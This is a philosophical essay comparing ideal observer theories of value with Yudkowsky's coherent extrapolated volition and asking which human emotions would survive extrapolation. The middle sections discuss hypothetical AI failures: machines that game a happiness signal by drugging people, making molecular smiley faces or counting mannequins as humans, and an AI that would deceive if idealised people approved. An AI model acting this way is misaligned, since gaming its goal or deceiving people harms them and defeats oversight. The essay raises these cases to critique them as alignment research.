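His objection to benevolence, however, applies to people, not to an ideal observer. The observer never has to resist temptation, so its benevolence only needs to be strong enough to make it favour one outcome over another. A theorist can therefore agree that benevolence doesn't explain well why people don't steal, and still use it to explain the observer's reactions. But the theorist then loses Hutcheson's simple explanation of why good people and the observer tend to want the same things.

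### Firth's case against love and compassion

In the passage Campbell quotes, Firth says it would not be a logical mistake to give his observer love and compassion. He left them out because he thought that whatever they contribute to judging comes from knowledge and disinterestedness, which his observer already has.

Sympathy is useful to human judges at least partly because it leads them to knowledge. A nurse who loves her patients notices that one of them has stopped finishing his tea, and finds out that he can no longer swallow without pain. If she writes this in the notes, a colder colleague on the next shift will know it too.

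But the argument works best for a judge who has to discover what is wrong, whereas the ideal observer's reactions determine what is wrong. The colder colleague knows from the notes that the patient is in pain, but she might not mind. Her indifference would be a failing in a nurse even if she never misjudged anything, but if the ideal observer were indifferent, the patient's pain would not matter morally.

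The objection to leaving concern out of the observer's description is that an all-knowing observer with no concern for anybody might react to nothing, or might enjoy watching people suffer.

Vivid imagination does not reliably prevent this, since a vindictive observer could misuse it. Campbell points out that when I imagine your toothache, I learn that it is as bad as mine would be, but I need something more to move from that to wanting yours to stop, such as the thought that I am no more important than you are.

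Disinterestedness alone does not supply this thought, though a defender of Firth might say it does. The defender could argue that the observer cannot object to a pain merely because the pain is its own, since that would be a particular interest. So if it objects to its own toothache, it must object equally to anybody's. This is a good argument, but an observer could satisfy the same requirement by objecting to no toothache, including its own. Firth's definition removes the selfish part of a normal person's dislike of pain, but does not guarantee that any dislike remains.

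That leaves the trait of being otherwise normal, which excludes sadists only if the theorist says which human beings count as normal. Campbell asks why a theorist would want to exclude them. Presumably ordinary people have some quality of character that matters for morality and that sadists and psychopaths lack. If so, he thinks the theorist should name that quality in the definition. He thinks it is caring about others' welfare for its own sake.

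### Campbell's benevolent observer

Many philosophers seem to have assumed that ideal observer theory already included benevolence. In 1972 R. M. Hare summarised the theory as requiring a judge who is impartial between everyone affected and "equally benevolent to them all", and he cited only Firth. In 1979 Brandt recognised that benevolence was not on Firth's list. He described a second version of the theory that added it, and named several philosophers, including Hume, Smith, Broad and himself, who had occasionally supported something like this version. Campbell found that none of them had defended the addition in print.

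The idea may come from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *Utilitarianism* that a person choosing between their own happiness and other people's should be as impartial as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". He did not explain why the spectator had to be benevolent.

Campbell does defend the addition. In his theory, what has moral value depends on the reactions of an observer with four traits:

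- The observer knows all the relevant facts.
- It is rational, in that it draws the conclusions that follow from what it knows and prefers more effective means to its ends.
- It is benevolent, which means that it has an impartial final care for the welfare of conscious creatures.
- It has the simplest psychology that allows it to have the other three traits.

To have a final care for something is to care about it for its own sake. A racing driver who cares about speed only because he wants to win does not have a final care for speed. Campbell is inclined to think that caring involves more than desiring, and quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall on the difference. If you are miserable, I will be frustrated if I merely want you to be well, but sad for you if I care about you. Campbell's observer is therefore likely to have a range of emotions, though Campbell leaves open whether desire alone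 would be enough.

The observer doesn't need to imagine everybody's experiences, because it already cares about people and knows how much each experience affects their welfare. This avoids an objection from Connie Rosati, who doubts that any single perspective could be right for assessing what experiences are worth to people with quite different perspectives.

Such an observer cannot be indifferent to suffering or enjoy it for its own sake, because the definition excludes both.

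If the observer is supposed to determine what is valuable, Campbell seems unable to justify choosing a benevolent observer on the ground that welfare is valuable. This raises Harrison's charge of circularity again, and David Enoch and Crispin Wright have made related objections.

Campbell first replies that his definition itself is not circular, because it does not contain the words "morally valuable" or anything equivalent. It describes the observer as caring about welfare, which a creature can do without having any moral beliefs.

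He admits that his reasons for choosing this observer are somewhat circular, but he thinks this is harmless because he is proposing an improved concept of moral value rather than analysing the one people already have. Enoch exempts revisions of this kind from his objection. Any such proposal has to start from existing beliefs about what morality concerns. For example, we know that an observer who cared only about the number of blades of grass in Mongolia would be a bad choice because morality is not about grass. Using a theorist's beliefs about value to help choose the observer does not defeat the theory, though the theory would fail if facts about value existed independently of the observer's responses.

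Campbell also points out that his opponents do much the same. Philosophers who believe in an independent moral rule against killing usually rely on how they feel about particular killings to support it.

These replies succeed against the charge that the definition is circular. Ben-Moshe makes a similar point about Smith's spectator, whose impartiality and sympathy reflect what we already associate with morality. But he assumes much less than Campbell, whose definition settles from the beginning that the welfare of every conscious creature matters. Ben-Moshe starts from a modest commitment that even a slaveholder accepts, that disputes between slaveholders call for an impartial judge, and he doesn't assume how far impartiality extends.

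### Explaining morality or assuming utilitarianism

Campbell argues that welfare would be valuable whatever the world were like. He contrasts its value with the coolness of portable record players. Suppose that things are cool if and because people in their twenties in Brooklyn call them cool. Those people might have disliked portable record players, which then would not have been cool. But a benevolent observer could not fail to care about welfare, because caring about welfare is what makes it benevolent.

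This is correct, but only because of what "benevolent" means. The same reasoning applied to a malevolent observer would show that suffering is valuable whatever the world is like. So Campbell needs a separate reason to choose a benevolent observer.

Campbell's reason is welfarism, the view that welfare is the only thing that matters morally for its own sake. He supports it with a thought experiment. If everybody were suffering terribly and you could flip a switch to make their lives go well without changing how free they are, he thinks there would clearly be some moral pressure to flip it. But he thinks there would be no pressure to flip a switch that made people much freer without making their lives go any better.

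Many people would flip the second switch too, because they think freedom matters in itself. Campbell says he has no argument that would change their minds. He also grants that his theory makes no argumentative progress over welfarism, but it adds an account of what moral value is. It explains to people who already accept welfarism how welfare could be valuable without any mind-independent moral facts, though it gives nobody else a reason to accept welfarism.

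Caring about welfare does not settle how to compare one person's welfare with another's. Campbell's observer adds up people's welfare, and Campbell calls the result a non-standard form of utilitarianism. He accepts what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He also wants to replace talk of duties and wrong acts with talk of what is better or worse. If asked whether the neighbour had wronged J., his observer could say only that the neighbour could have done something better.

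Even that depends on how much each of them benefits. Suppose the neighbour loves diving and J. would only quite like it, so that spending 150 euros on his own course benefits the neighbour more than spending it on J. would benefit J. Suppose also that J. soon forgets about it and nobody else finds out. Campbell's observer should then prefer the neighbour to keep his money. Smith's spectator imagines spending a day on the roof without lunch or thanks, and shares J.'s resentment however much the neighbour enjoys diving. Ben-Moshe stresses that Smith's spectator compares people's interests as each person sees them, and does not merge everybody's desires into one total.

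But benevolence does not have to lead to utilitarianism. Campbell's observer is utilitarian partly because he gives it almost no other psychological traits. A theorist could add benevolence to Firth's list and leave the observer otherwise normal. It would then care about everyone's welfare, but might also resent ingratitude and want people to get their fair share. Kawall's virtuous observer also has traits besides benevolence, including honesty and compassion, though Kawall concedes that this requires an independent account of the virtues.

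An observer of this mixed kind seems the most likely to react as thoughtful people do. But it brings back the ordinary human attitudes that Campbell wanted to keep out, including some prejudices. Benevolence should at least weaken disgust at old people in restaurants, though.

The theorist must also decide how benevolent the observer is. Ben-Moshe raises a related problem for Hume, who thought that a feeling of humanity common to everyone would bring moral judgements into agreement. This is hard to believe if humanity means benevolence, because people differ greatly in how benevolent they are. A very benevolent observer would let the neighbour keep his 150 euros, while a less benevolent one might side with J. It is hard to see how a theorist could choose between these observers without first deciding what the neighbour ought to have done.

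## How extrapolated volition starts from people's desires and emotions

Anyone who designs an ideal observer has to decide how benevolent it is, how much it fears death and whether it minds ingratitude. Yudkowsky (2004) did not want a few programmers to make such choices for everybody. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would base them on the desires and emotions of actual people, after some corrections.

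He meant this to answer only what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do. He thought it was harder to build one that would not wipe out humanity whatever its makers intended, and he complained that people prefer arguing about goals because it is more fun.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. If a friend knows the diamond is in box B but gives him box A anyway, the friend has done what Fred asked but has not helped him.

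Fred decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he wanted the diamond and would have asked for B if he had known where it was. Yudkowsky also considers that Fred would later be disappointed with box A and wish he had chosen differently, whereas box B would satisfy him. A predicted emotion is therefore part of the evidence for what Fred wants.

This case is easy because Fred would be almost the same person if he knew one more fact. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and the present Fred might not recognise the man he would become. Still, some of his present wishes already apply. For example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

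Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from the actual Fred to his volition a "dynamic". Its input might be a complete readout of Fred's brain or a rougher model of his mind, plus whatever else the AI knows. He leaves its workings almost entirely open, but points out that a procedure doesn't extrapolate volition just because someone says it does. For example, someone could make that claim about a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads meanings into its waving leaves.

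Yudkowsky doesn't recommend that people do this to their friends. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should drop the matter, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering for someone's own good.

### The four changes

Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky explains knowing more and thinking faster in terms of beliefs and plans, but both would also affect emotions.

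Anger often depends on a mistake like Fred's about the diamond. Suppose a woman wants her brother out of the family house because she thinks he sold their mother's ring, which has in fact fallen behind a drawer. If she knew this, she would stop being angry and would probably no longer want him out. But knowing more can also make a feeling stronger. If he did sell the ring, she may be angrier once she learns that he spent the money on himself.

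To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines somebody who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives a more emotional example, in which a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

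An argument can change what a person wants, but time might do so without any argument. Yudkowsky describes the ideal that the AI would approximate as letting someone sit and think for a year, or seeing what they would believe after fifty more years of growing up. A year is long enough for most people to calm down about most things. Yudkowsky's description does not distinguish between a man who stops being angry because he has noticed a flaw in his case, and so has learned something, and one who is just tired of being angry and may have learned nothing.

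The third change, being more the people we wished we were, acts on emotions directly. Fred has now decided to murder Steve, and says he has to because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is an excuse. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Fred would eventually learn that no such beings exist, but his wish to be free of hatred would remain and grow stronger. When the AI reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred decides against the murder and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

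The modelled Fred's horror is weaker evidence than it seems, because he might have been just as horrified at his earlier mildness if the AI had increased his hatred instead. Reducing the hatred is justified because the actual Fred wants to hate less, so the AI needs no rule against hatred. The case would be harder if Fred were proud of his hatred. Yudkowsky uses "humane" for what human beings wish they were, and wants the procedure to capture this as well as what they are like now.

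Arbital replaces this change with better self-knowledge and self-control. Its example is someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they are acting out of kindness. A printout of their emotions would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and seeing it might change the person's mind.

The fourth change, having grown up farther together, is included because somebody who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from somebody who lived among others. The AI therefore has to predict how people would influence one another. In the AI's model, as in Smith's account, people might moderate their anger when they notice how little others share it. Two neighbours who have hated each other since an argument about a hedge might get over it after another twenty years on the same street, or their dispute might escalate into a lawsuit.

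Yudkowsky hopes that this change will bring in social forces "contributing to niceness". That seems to favour nice emotions in advance, which he elsewhere refuses to do. He could reply that people themselves want only some influences to count. He suggests, for example, that they may not want the AI to search out the most appealing trash-talk television. He also requires, more generally, that the procedure use only the desires and parts of their personalities that people would want it to use. The procedure would check whether Fred wants his hatred of Steve to count before working out what Fred wants an AI to do.

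### Strong, weak and contested feelings

Yudkowsky describes the quality of an extrapolation with three measures, which he admits are makeshift:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Somebody who may or may not want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, has some spread. So does a teenager who might grow up to forgive her father or might never speak to him again.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Somebody is muddled who would not want a banana after getting one but would complain indignantly about not getting one. Fred is muddled if he refuses even to discuss whether box A might be empty, yet would be indignant to find it empty.
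- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. Box B is a short distance away, since Fred would readily agree. Sparing Steve is a medium distance away, because Fred would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, the present self finds the result incomprehensible.

Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are not muddled or spread out and no strong disagreement counters them. It rises as more people agree and falls as more disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. It also rises when people support a wish "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy", so the strength of a feeling can affect what the AI does.

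This differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but a village of a hundred people can illustrate the idea. Sixty of them would slightly prefer a car park to the old bell tower, ten would be heartbroken to lose the tower, and thirty don't care. If we count each slight preference as 1 and each heartbreak as 10, the tower wins by 100 to 60. It wins by more if many of the sixty also complain about traffic, because their preference is then muddled. But if another ten villagers would be heartbroken to see the tower stay, neither side's wish is coherent.

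Where people's extrapolated volitions disagree, the AI should leave the matter open. Yudkowsky, quoted on LessWrong, the online forum he founded, explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's volitions that agree, not that their volitions will agree. According to Arbital, if an AI found that people agree about not wanting a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, it should stop the machine and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

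The phrase about settled philosophy leaves room for what Hume called calm passions. The view of a woman who has calmly opposed the death penalty for forty years could count as much as that of someone in tears after just reading about an execution. In Arbital's example, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

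Yudkowsky thinks love is better suited to coherence than hatred is. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, as did Catholics and Protestants who hated each other in Belfast. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

The contrast between hatreds that cancel out and loves that add up is too simple. Hatreds cancel out when each side hates the other, but when a hundred million people hate the same small minority, their hatreds add up. Love can also conflict, as when two mothers each want the last hospital bed for their own child. Gandhi's love adds up with King's because it is love for everyone rather than for particular people.

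Under Yudkowsky's rules, stopping something requires less agreement than starting it, so predicted horror has more influence than predicted delight. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky doubts that this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but thinks it would probably justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

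Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules within two days but left them in the essay with a correction. He had confused an initial procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He now thought the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly in the description, because an AI that always had to compromise might never adopt a better procedure. The initial procedure could include them only if they did not cause this problem. The extra weight for stronger emotions is therefore a tentative suggestion.

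### Emotions as part of how people decide

Yudkowsky has no theory of what emotions are, but he says that the procedure passes through human emotion as well as moral argument and the ideas people share, because all of these change what people choose.

Yudkowsky explains why emotions matter by criticising people who want to give an AI four great moral principles or ten commandments. Such statements make sense only to somebody who already has human emotions. A nurse told to keep patients from harm knows that this does not mean tying them to their beds. Yudkowsky imagines human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where each term scores an outcome x. Even if programmers managed to copy the first ten, the AI would ignore the rest, and it might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

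Yudkowsky wants the procedure to extrapolate people's judgements about which emotions are good, along with everything else in their minds. A programmer who had the AI extrapolate only people's compassion and leave out their hatred would already be relying on such a judgement, which itself came from a human mind. He treats disgust in the same way. The procedure is supposed to use the part of people that thinks "yuck" when they imagine an awful future, as those who worry about extrapolated volition tend to do.

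Yudkowsky admits that the sum of drives is only a rough picture. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Collective Volition* (12 June 2004), he explains that human beings are not expected-utility maximisers. An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that trying to transfer each person's numbers to the AI would fail, because people do not decide in this way. The AI should instead treat a person as a process that produces decisions, and ask what extrapolated humankind would decide. What humankind would want is only a special case of that question. He notes that in the original mathematics, people's wants come from their decisions. If somebody's decisions obey certain consistency rules, we can describe that person as maximising some expected utility.

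Real decisions often break these rules. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of numbers fits these preferences, because onions would have to score both higher and lower than mushrooms. We can still help this person by seeing what they choose when offered all three, working out which they would enjoy most, or letting them choose and only making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

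The June post does not discuss emotions, but the change from wants to decisions makes them easier to include. A grieving man may have no particular outcome in mind, yet his grief affects nearly everything he decides. An accurate model of how he makes decisions would have to include that grief, even if a list of his wants did not.

### The AI predicts how people would react

In CEV, the AI predicts how the people it models would react. It does not need to approve or disapprove of anything itself, as the judge in Firth's theory does, because it can predict an emotion without feeling it. Yudkowsky wanted to set up the AI's question so that answering it would be a matter of "simple fact".

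The AI could therefore be dispassionate in the strongest sense, indifferent to everything, and its predictions could still be accurate. It would be wrong if it predicted that people would welcome something they would in fact hate.

The AI acts as well as predicts. Yudkowsky wanted it to treat its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. It would still add no approval or disapproval of its own. In the June post, he rejects the idea that it would treat humanity's volition as data and then try to satisfy it. An AI that aimed only to satisfy people might alter them to make them easy to satisfy.

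Yudkowsky says the result of CEV has no moral authority, and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if he disagreed with it. In this respect CEV is a plan for an AI rather than an account of what makes acts right.

LessWrong also has a separate page on a moral theory based on extrapolated volition. According to this theory, what is right for a person at a given moment depends on where their current way of making decisions would lead after extrapolation. A pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" refers to the extrapolation of your actual mind, not your drugged one.

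An accurate prediction of someone's feelings might require a model so detailed that it would itself be a person with feelings. The AI would then cause the suffering it was trying to predict. Yudkowsky replied that he can imagine people approximately without creating new people. A rough prediction might be enough, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree about something. But he worried that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results, and told people to ask him again in a year.

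Yudkowsky also considered a human check, which he called the Last Judge. This would be one person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answers only yes or no. The job would be difficult because a horrified judge would have to decide whether the procedure had failed or morality had improved. An American from 1800 might be horrified by the America of 2000, and Yudkowsky thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage. The Last Judge resembles the impartial judge of ideal observer theory, but can only veto the outcome and does not determine what is good.

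### Hibbard's machines that love people

In a 2001 article, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines should have emotions to guide their learning, and that the main one should be unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones, to reward those machines when people are happy and penalise them when people are unhappy.

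In a May 2003 message quoted in Hibbard's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky objected that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy such a machine's goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argued that CEV was less original than it looked. Any intelligent system predicts the future, so he thought extrapolation belonged to the theory of intelligence and not to a theory of what AI should value. He found the rest of CEV similar to his own plan to recognise people's happiness and unhappiness, combine them by some formula, give heavy weight to the future and learn what makes people happy in the long run. He also saw a parallel between Yudkowsky's extra weight for "no" and his own extra weight for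 unhappiness.

The comparison overlooks the machine's goals. Any capable machine might be able to predict what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, but somebody has to design it to act on that prediction rather than on Fred's mood. Arbital says that giving vegetarians pepperoni pizza would not be helping them, even if they would enjoy it more than any other pizza. Similarly, a widow might refuse a pill that would stop her missing her husband. Hibbard's machine would have a reason to give her the pill anyway, but under CEV her refusal counts, as long as she would still refuse if she knew more and had thought about it longer.

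Hibbard makes a better point about recognising emotions. He notes that Yudkowsky mocks a machine that mistakes smiley faces for happy people, yet relies on one that changes the rules when people scream. The scream stands for any strong revulsion that the AI predicts, but the AI still has to recognise revulsion correctly. Yudkowsky concedes in his potted plant example that a procedure can fail to track anybody's mind.

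Hibbard also doubted that people's volitions would converge. Yudkowsky had already said that the AI should shut down safely if they didn't, but Hibbard replied that this would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. He also criticised CEV for assuming a final state of humanity, and preferred that people and the AI keep interacting. This criticism is less fair, because Yudkowsky did not expect humanity to use CEV forever and wanted people to be able to replace it.

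The two argued again in 2006, mostly about happiness. Yudkowsky had written a draft chapter asking whether Hibbard's AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky answers that the AI would not compare its code with what the programmers meant, because the AI is the code. While it is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody trains it not to count them as smiles. Once it is powerful enough to make them, their vast number outweighs the programmers' frowns. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in his later essay *Magical Categories*.

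He is right that telling two things apart does not settle which one a person values. People who drink diet cola know that it contains no sugar and enjoy the sweetness anyway.

By 2004 Hibbard had revised his design so that the machine keeps learning what humans and happiness are, and those it currently recognises as human confirm or correct what it learns. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the earlier design. The revision might catch early mistakes, but if the machine ever classified a mannequin as human, it would also treat the mannequin's agreement as confirmation.

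### What became of the proposal

Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete because it mixed up two purposes, but he kept the proposal. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still refers readers to the essay for the view that nobody should build an AI around a collection of things its programmers like, such as socialism, libertarianism or making people happy. An older LessWrong wiki page, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is therefore misleading when it reports that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately.

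Arbital presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal. It advises against trying this with a first AI, which it says should carry out limited tasks.

Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in a note he added there in 2023. The note discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which parties with different values bargain, and a random party becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg had noticed that this gives too much power to people with terrible wishes. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody but themselves. If heaven is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0, and hell is worth −100, then a random dictator has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 for everyone else. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% everything in return for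 a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should start from this model. He added that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt anyway, even with a long time to think about it.

Yudkowsky's recent work is about a more basic danger. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It argues that such an AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, even if its makers wanted it to follow CEV.

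According to the forum post *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient …*, AI companies are not attempting coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), and their approach is closer to writing a list of virtues for the AI to uphold. Researchers still discuss CEV, though often as a predecessor to newer ideas. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also addresses what is good for people, but does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. It also predicts that many actors will pursue different goals, instead of one superintelligence shaping the future.

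*Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that its only test of correctness is what humanity would want. If idealised people would approve of some kindly deception, an AI that followed CEV would deceive. *Position* proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no volition can override, and allows values to differ beyond that minimum.

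Yudkowsky's question about compassion and hatred applies here too, since somebody had to decide that honesty belongs in the minimum. *Position* answers that almost any set of goals needs honesty to succeed, but grants that this is not guaranteed. A family that hides a diagnosis from a dying grandmother may well think their goal doesn't need honesty.

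## Which emotions would survive extrapolation

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from people's actual loves, grudges and dislikes, but that does not settle which of them would still count after the corrections. A useful test is an example on LessWrong in which a person stops wanting green shoes outlawed after a printout of their emotions shows how bitter they are. Several things have to happen between seeing the printout and dropping the idea.

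### How self-knowledge removes a wish

Suppose the person is a town councillor who believes she wants the ban because green dye gives people rashes. The printout shows her that she is bitter. She drops the ban only once she also notices that she wanted it mainly out of bitterness, since worry about rashes alone would have led her to ask for a warning label, and decides that bitterness is a bad reason for a law.

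Without that last step, she would keep the wish. A councillor who thinks people in green shoes deserve whatever they get could read the same printout and agree with every line. So the information removes the wish only when combined with a standard she already holds. The same is true of Fred, who already believed that hatred is never a good reason to kill.

The bitterness itself may survive too. She could give up the ban and still cross the road to avoid green shoes.

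Every feeling has a cause, so it is not obvious why learning the cause should ever discredit the feeling. A man who learns that he is kind to strangers because his grandmother was will probably go on being kind.

Learning what caused an emotion seems to discredit it when the emotion depends on a belief and the cause is no evidence for that belief. Suppose a councillor thinks there is something wrong with green shoes because a boy wearing them pushed her into a canal when she was seven. If he had worn brown shoes, she would now be campaigning against brown ones, so her bitterness is no evidence about people who wear green. Learning this takes away her grounds for the belief. A mother would also have loved whichever baby she had, but nobody thinks this discredits her love. This seems to be because she need not believe her baby is better than other babies.

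Learning one's motive does not always remove the reason to act. A woman who gives to a malaria charity might learn from her own printout that she mostly wants to outdo her sister. She may be embarrassed, but she still has a good reason to give because the mosquito nets work, whereas the councillor has no second reason like this.

Extrapolation also requires deciding which changes of mind should count. LessWrong distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that merely change people's minds, because a list of everything that would change somebody's mind might include a rotating spiral that hacks the brain. The distinction depends on the conditions that people would themselves endorse. The printout meets those conditions because most people would accept learning about their own motives as a fair way to change their minds. This test again relies on standards that people already have.

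### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt tried to test desires without relying on such standards. In 1959 he had defined "better" by what a calm, impartial judge would prefer, but in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he asked which of a person's own desires would remain once that person knew the facts.

Brandt called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, although it is not the treatment that psychologists offer under similar names. In his description, quoted in Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is irrational if it would fade as a result, and rational otherwise. Brandt applied the test only to things that people want or avoid for their own sake. He did not make clear why, but Sennett suggests that such desires would resist the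 facts most, so a test that works on them should also work on desires for things wanted only as means. Brandt then proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the result. Nobody may sway the person with prestige, reward, punishment or evaluative language, or artificially induce a state such as relaxation. This rules out a helper calming the person down, although Brandt had once made calmness part of the definition.

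For the councillor, the procedure might mean picturing the canal every time she drafts the ban, and then picturing the harmless postman who wears green trainers. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes cognitive psychotherapy as essentially an attempt to modify idiosyncratic childhood associations, partly by training people to distinguish things they have lumped together. The councillor would learn to tell the postman from the boy. This explains fairly well why the canal matters, since her aversion has spread from one boy to thousands of people who never pushed her.

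The same chapter objects that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The objection seems right, because the test depends only on what would happen to a desire. For example, someone can tire of a song after hearing it forty times without discovering anything wrong with it.

Stubborn desires cause the opposite problem. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that no information will remove them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett points out that this includes the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. It would also make every desire of a severely psychotic person rational, if no facts could influence that person.

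Sennett suggests that desires could fall into three categories. Facts would weaken irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and leave non-rational ones unchanged. This fits the cases better, but it doesn't settle how to treat the non-rational desires. We can't ignore them, since much of what people care about most, including their children, may belong in that category.

Yudkowsky can count a compulsive eater's wish not to crave food against the craving, even if no fact the man could learn would remove the craving. Brandt has no such method. But it helps only people who are unhappy with the desires they have.

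### When knowledge sickens or numbs

Some harmless desires might fail Brandt's test. The philosopher Allan Gibbard raised a case against Brandt in which vivid knowledge of people's innards spoils an appetite. A man who enjoys dinner parties, for instance, might stop wanting to go if he often pictured in detail what was going on inside the other guests. Everything he pictured would be true, but it would be silly to conclude that his enjoyment had been irrational.

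Brandt could reply that the information has to be relevant. But if information is relevant whenever it would change the desire, then facts about the guests' intestines are relevant. If it is relevant only when it *ought* to change the desire, he has brought back the kind of standard he wanted to avoid.

Extrapolation might weaken compassion in a similar way. About sixty million people die every year. Somebody who imagined each death vividly might care about all of them, or might stop being able to care about any. If "knowing more" made the people in the AI's model stop caring, many of them might want very little.

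The American philosopher Peter Railton proposed a change that helps the dinner guest. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), Railton asks what the fully informed person would want his actual, less informed self to want, rather than what he wants for himself. The man who can no longer face dinner parties can see that his ignorant self would enjoy one, and can want him to go.

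Railton's proposal needs the informed self to have some goodwill towards his actual self. Shemmer says that if the informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would conclude that he perversely wanted the actual self to suffer, not that hard work was good for the actual self. Stipulating that the informed self is benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent towards somebody means trying to promote their well-being, and well-being is what Railton set out to define. So his proposal works for an informed self who is merely disgusted, but it may fail for one who has gone numb, because he might not care what happens to anybody, including his actual self.

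Shemmer improves the proposal by requiring that the informed self be able to justify his advice, at least to somebody the actual self has good reason to trust. The informed self might, for example, have undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. He may want his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so just because he was told to. Even with this condition, Shemmer thinks the proposal does not match what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

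Shemmer's condition is still useful for emotions. "I looked at too many deaths" explains why somebody stopped caring but gives nobody else a reason to stop, whereas "he never took the ring" is a reason to stop being angry with a brother. An extrapolation that followed the condition could therefore ignore the numbness and keep the forgiveness. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should use only those parts of a person that the person would want it to use supports the same conclusion, since few people would want their compassion fatigue to count.

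### Wishing to feel less

Most people would like to be less jealous or less quick to anger. Some would like to go much further. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, mentions the Stoics' advice to think of the people we love as mere human beings. A man who followed this advice completely might have the same goodwill towards his wife as towards anyone else. If the AI extrapolated his wish to be like this, the result would be very like Firth's observer. If he wished to have no feelings at all, his extrapolated self might not react to anything, and the puzzle about the dispassionate judge would return.

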